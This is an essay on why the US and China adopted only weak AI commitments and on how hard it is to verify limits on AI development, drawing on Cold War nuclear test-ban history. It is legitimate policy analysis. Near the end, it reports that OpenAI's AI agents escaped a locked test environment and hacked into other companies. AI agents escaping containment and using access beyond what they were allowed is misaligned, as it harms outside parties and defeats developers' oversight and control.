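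So a silent year should lower their estimate only from 20 to 15 per cent. If Beijing reported 90 per cent of incidents, silence would lower it to about 2 per cent. Officials can't know which reporting rate is closer to the truth, especially when neither government has defined an incident. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep gathering intelligence and to agree on a definition, but not to refuse the channel, because an alert could still prevent a disaster.

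### China's objection to transparency

Chinese officials and scholars have given different reasons for refusing, mostly when discussing nuclear weapons. They argue that transparency favours the stronger side, so countries with large arsenals should disclose more and make cuts first. They also argue that a country should begin by making its intentions clear, as China does by promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

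This is more than an excuse, because full disclosure would endanger the weaker country and hardly affect the stronger one. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and an enemy that knows where they are has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The enemy then has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of destroying them all and escaping retaliation. If it does not know where five of them are, it has almost no chance. A country with 1,500 missiles could publish every location and still expect 75 to survive. The argument is somewhat weaker now that China has built up its arsenal to more than 600 warheads.

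For AI, which country would lose more from disclosure depends on what is disclosed. China is weaker in chips. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese chips were probably many years behind, and inspectors in Chinese chip factories could tell Washington whether that was true and whether US export controls were working. Disclosing training methods would hurt the leader most, because the follower could copy them, so American companies have more to fear there. Each country therefore has a reason to resist the kind of transparency the other most wants.

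None of the four commitments requires either country to disclose numbers, locations or methods. The incident channel comes closest, since a government that reports an accident admits that its developers lost control of something and may reveal what their systems can do, but the government decides what to report. The lack of a definition makes the channel less useful, but it probably also made it easier to accept. The objection doesn't explain the refusals either. Signatories of the A Coruña document were asked to share information only where doing so was consistent with national security, so China could have signed it and kept its secrets.

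### Giving a rival status

Some Americans might decline a promise because making it treats China as an equal. That is a real drawback for the United States, and Beijing values the recognition. Xi told Trump in September that both countries were major AI powers, and China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said that both countries were very powerful and should lead the world towards peace together, according to 杨 and 王.

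Concern about China's status may matter to critics of the talks, but it does not explain the Trump administration's choices. If the administration had been trying to deny China status, it would have preferred the international texts, because China would have been one signatory among dozens in A Coruña and would have had no special standing in Paris. The administration declined those texts and made its promises at summits between the two presidents, where China gains the most prestige.

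### What the contrast shows about each kind of measure

The two governments' willingness to make declarations depended on who was asking, how many other countries were involved, and the exact wording. They accepted human control over nuclear weapons in Lima, but a year later they did not support a UN resolution on the same subject. The promise was unverifiable both times, so better verification would have done little to produce more declarations. More political effort could have produced them, since about six months of it was enough in Lima.

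Confidence-building measures also needed no advance in verification, but they required more of a working relationship, because each side has to respond when the other calls. Washington and Beijing could have set up an incident channel in 2024, when they already had official talks on AI, but they did so only once relations had improved and both leaders were worried about AI. Bessent also expects the new dialogue to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. If it does, the two governments will have taken up a proposal that researchers had been making without success for years. The main difficulty with such measures comes later, when an official has to decide whether to tell a rival about an embarrassing accident, so the channel can't be judged until one side has had something to report.

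The contrast gives only indirect evidence about limits on AI development. The arguments for refusing are weak for the four commitments, which require little of either country, but much stronger for a compute cap. Breaking a cap could bring a large advantage, a more open country would find it harder to cheat, and the inspections that would correct this imbalance would expose secrets. These are reasons a government might refuse a limit, but there is no public sign that either government has proposed one to the other. When Trump ruled out strong regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he opposed controlling the technology at all and did not say that China would cheat.

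## Did distrust make verification look less feasible than it was?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Moscow offered to accept three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of that August left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspectors. Although the two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work, a difference of four inspections a year seems too small to be a purely technical obstacle.

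The numbers reflected a real technical problem. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake, so someone might have to visit the site. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the American position back to a quota of 20 inspections, meant to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If ten of the 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 inspections would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one test, seven a 53 per cent chance, and three a 27 per cent chance. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But neither government could learn from seismology whether a 27 per cent risk of exposure would deter Moscow.

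Both governments changed the number of inspections they would accept for reasons that had little to do with seismology. American officials lowered theirs from 20 to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the Soviets agreed on how inspections would work. The Soviets usually said three, refused all inspections in late 1961, and returned to two or three in December 1962. Before that last offer, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

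Each side also had other reasons to hold back. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a clear case of the transparency–security trade-off. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that only an energetic testing programme could achieve or maintain American superiority in nuclear weapons, an objection that more inspections would not have resolved.

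Better technology soon made it possible to check these explanations. In July 1965 officials at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) calculated that three inspections a year would now detect as much as seven would have in 1963, so Moscow's old offer now met Washington's earlier standard. In the example above, if seismologists could rule out enough earthquakes to shorten the list from 100 events to 45, three inspections would have a 54 per cent chance of reaching a nuclear test.

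Better seismology had nearly settled the argument about the number of inspections, but it had not brought a treaty any closer. Khrushchev had withdrawn the offer on 15 July 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, and his successors maintained that no inspections were needed. When the Americans said in April 1965 that they were ready to reconsider verification in light of technical progress, the Soviet delegate replied that the obstacles were political, not scientific. The Joint Chiefs now argued that a few inspections would make little difference, because inspectors would not know where to look for a test that nobody had detected. The agency existed to promote arms control and may have been too optimistic about detection, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also thought that the United States should publicly reduce its demands.

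### Who decides what is adequate?

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has studied the test ban talks since the 1980s, argues that the standard of verification is a political choice. In Daley's summary, technical evidence sets a range of plausible standards, since instruments have detection limits and evasion has drawbacks, and politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

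*Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher, 2019) describes three standards that American officials have used. In the first decade of the Cold War, many demanded "foolproof" verification. In the 1960s, a group of strategists around Thomas Schelling argued for "adequate" verification, which would catch militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, a much stricter standard, because it believed that even low-level cheating could give the Soviets an advantage. The same monitoring system could meet the second standard and fail the other two.

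The American dispute of 1965 fits this description. The arms control agency and the Joint Chiefs both accepted that small underground tests might escape detection. The agency thought such tests were unlikely to affect the balance of power, but the Chiefs thought they could.

Officials can disagree like this in good faith, because the same clean inspection leaves a suspicious government with more doubt than a trusting one. Suppose a government will sign only if a clean inspection would lower its estimate of the chance that its rival is cheating to 10 per cent. If its estimate starts at 20 per cent, it needs inspectors who would catch a cheat about 56 per cent of the time. If it starts at 70 per cent, they would have to catch a cheat about 95 per cent of the time. A system that catches 80 per cent of cheats would therefore satisfy the first government but not the second. Distrust can thus make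 verification less feasible even when both governments are reasoning correctly.

There was some bad faith too. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) reports that Reagan officials such as Richard Perle and Caspar Weinberger insisted on terms that the American public would like and Moscow would hate, and that opponents of agreements in the administration were confident that Soviet leaders would never accept inspections. Reagan himself hoped that they might. The study ends with the administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified, so for that administration, at least, the difficulty of verification was not the decisive objection.

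Van Der Vink and Paine reach a similar conclusion about the 1980s in *The politics of verification* (1993). In that decade, the two countries spent eight years renegotiating how to check two older limits on nuclear testing, which both had observed since 1977. They say that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty in American monitoring and presented it as a fatal flaw of seismology. In their view, the main obstacle was that several administrations wanted to keep developing new warheads. When the Senate debated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, opponents again said that it could not be verified. *Renovating Arms Control* (2000) replied that any test small enough to escape notice would be too small for weapons designers to learn anything useful from it.

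But some of the opponents' doubts had a technical basis. A country can hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. This works in principle, but the country has to find the right rock, dig an enormous hole in secret and contain the radioactive gas. Daley observes that opponents of a ban emphasised that such cheating was possible, while supporters emphasised how difficult it was, and that people could not decide how much weight to give each point from the physics alone.

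Coe and Vaynman think that Gallagher and others give domestic politics too much weight. In their view, hawks can block agreements only because the transparency–security trade-off is usually severe. If the other side could safely admit enough inspectors to make cheating pointless, hawks would have few grounds to object. This explains Khrushchev's behaviour well. It explains the Joint Chiefs' position less well, since they objected to losing the tests themselves, and it doesn't explain the Reagan administration's position at all. Gallagher concluded in 1990 that agreement on verification requires the important players to want a treaty and to find the drawbacks of workable checks acceptable, which leaves room for both causes.

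### Inspections accepted in 1987

Reagan's officials were wrong about what Moscow would accept. American negotiators had demanded inspections for decades, which the Soviets regarded as spying. Allan Krass wrote in a 1985 book for SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, that Americans considered promises to disarm empty without controls, while Soviets considered inspection without disarmament espionage. Krass thought both sides were sincere. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the INF Treaty, and the two countries carried out more than 230 of them in the first year, according to an entry in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

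Most of these inspections needed no new technology. Inspectors checked missiles against a list and watched crews destroy them, which they could have done in 1964. Soviet leaders had changed their minds about which information would really hurt them if an inspector learned it. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, and a change of leadership can alter those beliefs faster than engineers can build a better sensor.

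The treaty was also easy to inspect. It banned a whole class of missiles, so finding even one in service would have proved a violation. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 1988, argued that the Soviets had almost no motive to cheat, because the treaty left them ways to make up for the missiles they gave up. It also asked whether, if American officials became suspicious and inspectors found nothing, Washington would be reassured or conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records that the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019. By then the inspections had been over for more than a decade.

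### Research that came before the treaty

Scientists worked on how to verify a complete test ban before their governments had agreed to one. Sweden suggested a "detection club" for sharing seismic data in 1964. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out, as its first task, how seismic stations around the world could pass data to common centres, and what this would require. The group was still meeting, under a Swedish chairman, Ola Dahlman, when it reported to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). In 1984 it ran a full technical test, using mostly basic measurements from the stations' recordings, according to Console in *The GSE Story*.

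At the time, nuclear talks between the superpowers had broken down, and Washington did not want a complete test ban. The group kept working, and when formal negotiations began in 1994, seismic monitoring was much more developed than the treaty's other methods, which detect sound waves in air and water or sample the air for radioactivity. The negotiators finished in 1996 and adopted much of what the group had developed.

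The group's work made the treaty easier to write but could not make governments want one. The treaty has not entered into force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it. Daley adds that the group had two decades to work and could rely on existing arms control institutions. An equivalent group for AI would have neither, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that begin with national or unofficial exercises.

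### Daley's feedback loop

Daley expects verification and distrust to make each other worse in AI. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use that doubt to argue that the checks are inadequate and demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it makes inspectors better at both checking and spying.

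The damage the loop does depends on how strongly each side reacts. In a made-up case, inspectors ask for 60 per cent of a country's chip records and the country offers 50. For every point the offer falls short of 60, the inspectors raise their demand by half a point, and for every point the demand rises above 60, the country cuts its offer by half a point. The demand settles near 67 and the offer near 47, so the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. If each side reacts by a full point instead of half, the gap keeps growing, and the offer falls by 10 points a round until it reaches zero after five rounds. If the country had offered 60 at the start, neither side would have moved. In this example, technology determines the first gap, because better tools let inspectors manage with fewer records, and distrust determines how much the gap grows.

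The test ban talks followed only part of this pattern. American demands rose in 1959, when new data suggested, wrongly, that small tests were much harder to identify than scientists had thought. They then fell from 20 inspections to seven, while the Soviet offer went up and down with politics. The United States could lower its demands because its seismologists and spies were learning more from outside the Soviet Union. Monitoring from outside is harder with AI, because satellite images don't show what a data centre's chips are doing.

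No government has negotiated a limit on AI, so the loop remains a prediction about AI talks. Opponents would likely begin with the questions that Daley says a compute threshold would raise: how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how reliably, how quickly, and how it should count a run spread over several sites. The answers could decide whether a treaty is possible. With the tools of 2026, resident inspectors could probably catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at declared sites, but nobody could be confident of catching a hidden run of 10²⁴. An official who insists on reliably catching the hidden run has ruled out an agreement, and could do so either because they really fear small runs or because they don't want an agreement. Daley warns that some demands will be "killer amendments" presented as engineering requirements.

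To slow the loop, Daley recommends that both countries agree in advance on which forms of cheating to test for, disclose who pays for the tests, and have independent groups repeat them. IFP similarly suggests a contest in which teams would run real AI work on small clusters of chips, make mock agreements with each other about how to use them, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Such tests would make it harder to keep arguing from hypothetical evasions, since a sceptic could try one and publish the result, though they would not settle how much risk is tolerable.

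### Fifty people

Some of the difficulty of verifying AI limits comes from how little anyone has worked on it. Amodo dates the field to a spring 2020 paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Google, several universities and think tanks proposed using established methods from computer security, hardware and cryptography to make claims about AI development checkable. More than six years later, IFP counted barely 50 people in the world working on technical AI verification, and called even that figure optimistic. Most of the promising ideas had not become working prototypes, and teams had only begun pilot tests of equipment on racks of AI chips.

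Nobody seems to have published a total for what governments or AI companies spend on verification research. Public money funds at least one project, the team that attacks Lucid Computing's test equipment. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that two American research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, set up verification programmes, and said that no organisation was responsible for having the tools ready if governments needed them soon. The equipment is expensive for a university but not for a government or a large AI company. IFP puts a single advanced server at hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack at more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes at tens of millions.

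Developing verification tools would take five years of serious effort, according to the Oxford report. If governments had started in 2020, they might have had some of the tools they lacked in 2026. This is speculative, because chips and training methods have changed a great deal since 2020, and few officials then expected to need such tools.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support joint work with other countries on the technology and rules that would let governments "deliberately pace" AI that develops AI. By August the statement had more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and disagreed with each other about much else,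 according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked for the option of slowing down rather than for a pause, on the grounds that no company or country could safely slow down alone.

A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the statement, and he reportedly talked to the White House about building the tools, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described.

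### Low demand or lost hope?

The years of low investment could mean that few people in power wanted a limit on AI, or that they wanted one but thought it could never be verified. A government that badly wanted a limit would have had good reason to fund verification research even if success was unlikely. Suppose a research programme costs $100 million and a government thinks a verified limit would be worth $10 billion to it. The programme is worth funding if it has more than a 1 per cent chance of leading to an agreement. A government that spends almost nothing must either value a limit at much less than $10 billion or be almost certain that the research would fail.

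Some informed people were close to certain that verification would fail, and Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 forecast of "insurmountable challenges" gave officials a serious reason to expect this. But officials in Washington did not sound hopeless about verification in 2025, when they predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control. Governments can pay for verification research when they think they might need it, as the United States did during the Cold War. The Pentagon's research agency ran a large programme, Project Vela, to detect nuclear tests, and the country kept improving its seismology while its officials disagreed about whether a complete test ban was desirable.

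The AI companies also seem to have done little on verification more because it was a low priority than because they thought it was hopeless. They could have afforded prototypes years ago, and the signatories of the July statement clearly think the tools can be built. The companies did have an excuse for leaving the work to others. IFP says that the work is too far from a commercial product for industry to do alone, and China would be unlikely to trust a device that an American AI company had designed by itself.

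Distrust can also lead a government to invest little in verification tools even when it wants a limit and believes the tools are possible. In the example above, suppose engineers have a 20 per cent chance of building good enough tools, but the government sees only a 5 per cent chance that its rival would then sign. The combined chance is 1 per cent, so the programme barely breaks even. If better relations raised the chance of signing to 25 per cent, the same research would be worth five times its cost. Years of hostility can therefore leave both governments without tools they could have built, even though officials who later say the tools don't exist will be correct. It is impossible to measure how much of the shortage in 2026 arose this way, but the low number of researchers is hard to explain by technical difficulty alone.

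### What better relations would not fix

Several of the difficulties would remain even if the United States and China trusted each other. Millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner, small clusters look like ordinary computer rooms, and nobody has a reliable way to check a ban on research. A more trusting government might accept more doubt about all three, but its inspectors would still not find the hidden chips.

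The nuclear cases also make research look more effective than it is, because they are cases where it succeeded. Historians can say that American officials overestimated the difficulty of monitoring tests because they know that seismology turned out well, but an official in 1963 could not have known that it would. Other efforts failed. Negotiators spent a decade trying to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention without success, and two rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed partly because nobody could prove what a spacecraft was for. The pessimists may have been right in those cases.

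The signals seismologists had to detect also stayed the same. An explosion of a given size in a given kind of rock produced the same waves in 1996 as in 1963, so every improvement in their instruments was a permanent gain. By contrast, the computation needed to train an AI model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three a year, so inspectors could double the sensitivity of their equipment every year and still fall behind. More research funding would help, but spending two decades testing verification methods, which suited the test ban, might produce a system for checking something that no longer mattered.

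### A government that expects to win

Even perfect monitoring would not persuade a government to accept limits if it expected to win the race outright. Daley points out that warning a rival about large training runs is attractive only when neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expects its lead to become decisive would give up part of it by warning its rival, and only the country that expects to fall behind would want the warnings.

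The two cautious governments described at the start each valued mutual restraint at 10 and failed to get it only because neither could be sure the other would comply. Suppose instead that one of them believes racing would bring it a lasting monopoly worth 15, whatever its rival does. Because 15 is more than 10, it will race even if it is certain the other would comply, so better monitoring would not change its decision.

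If one government correctly expects to beat the other in AI development, their interests conflict, and neither the verification explanation nor the race-framing explanation accounts for its refusal to sign an agreement. It would refuse even with good enough monitoring, whereas the verification explanation implies that such monitoring would produce a deal. It would have the same reason to refuse if nobody had ever described AI as a race, whereas the race-framing explanation implies that the two governments would find common ground if companies and officials stopped doing so. The race-framing explanation would apply only if lobbyists or officials had persuaded the government to expect a victory that was not really within reach.

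A government with a lead may still accept limits. In 1965 the American arms control agency thought that a ban on larger underground tests would preserve the American lead in small thermonuclear warheads, because the Soviets could catch up only by testing. Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that a country that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through a deal in which its rival accepts second place. Such a deal might work for a modest lead, but it is hard to imagine one for superintelligence, because the rival would have to accept permanent inferiority and trust the winner not to abuse its superiority.

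American officials often say that the United States must keep its lead in AI, but it is much less clear whether they expect the lead to become decisive. If they do, they have a reason to refuse a limit even if inspectors could verify that China was complying. If they only hope to stay a few months ahead, they also have to consider that they might lose the lead, and they would then want to know what China was training.
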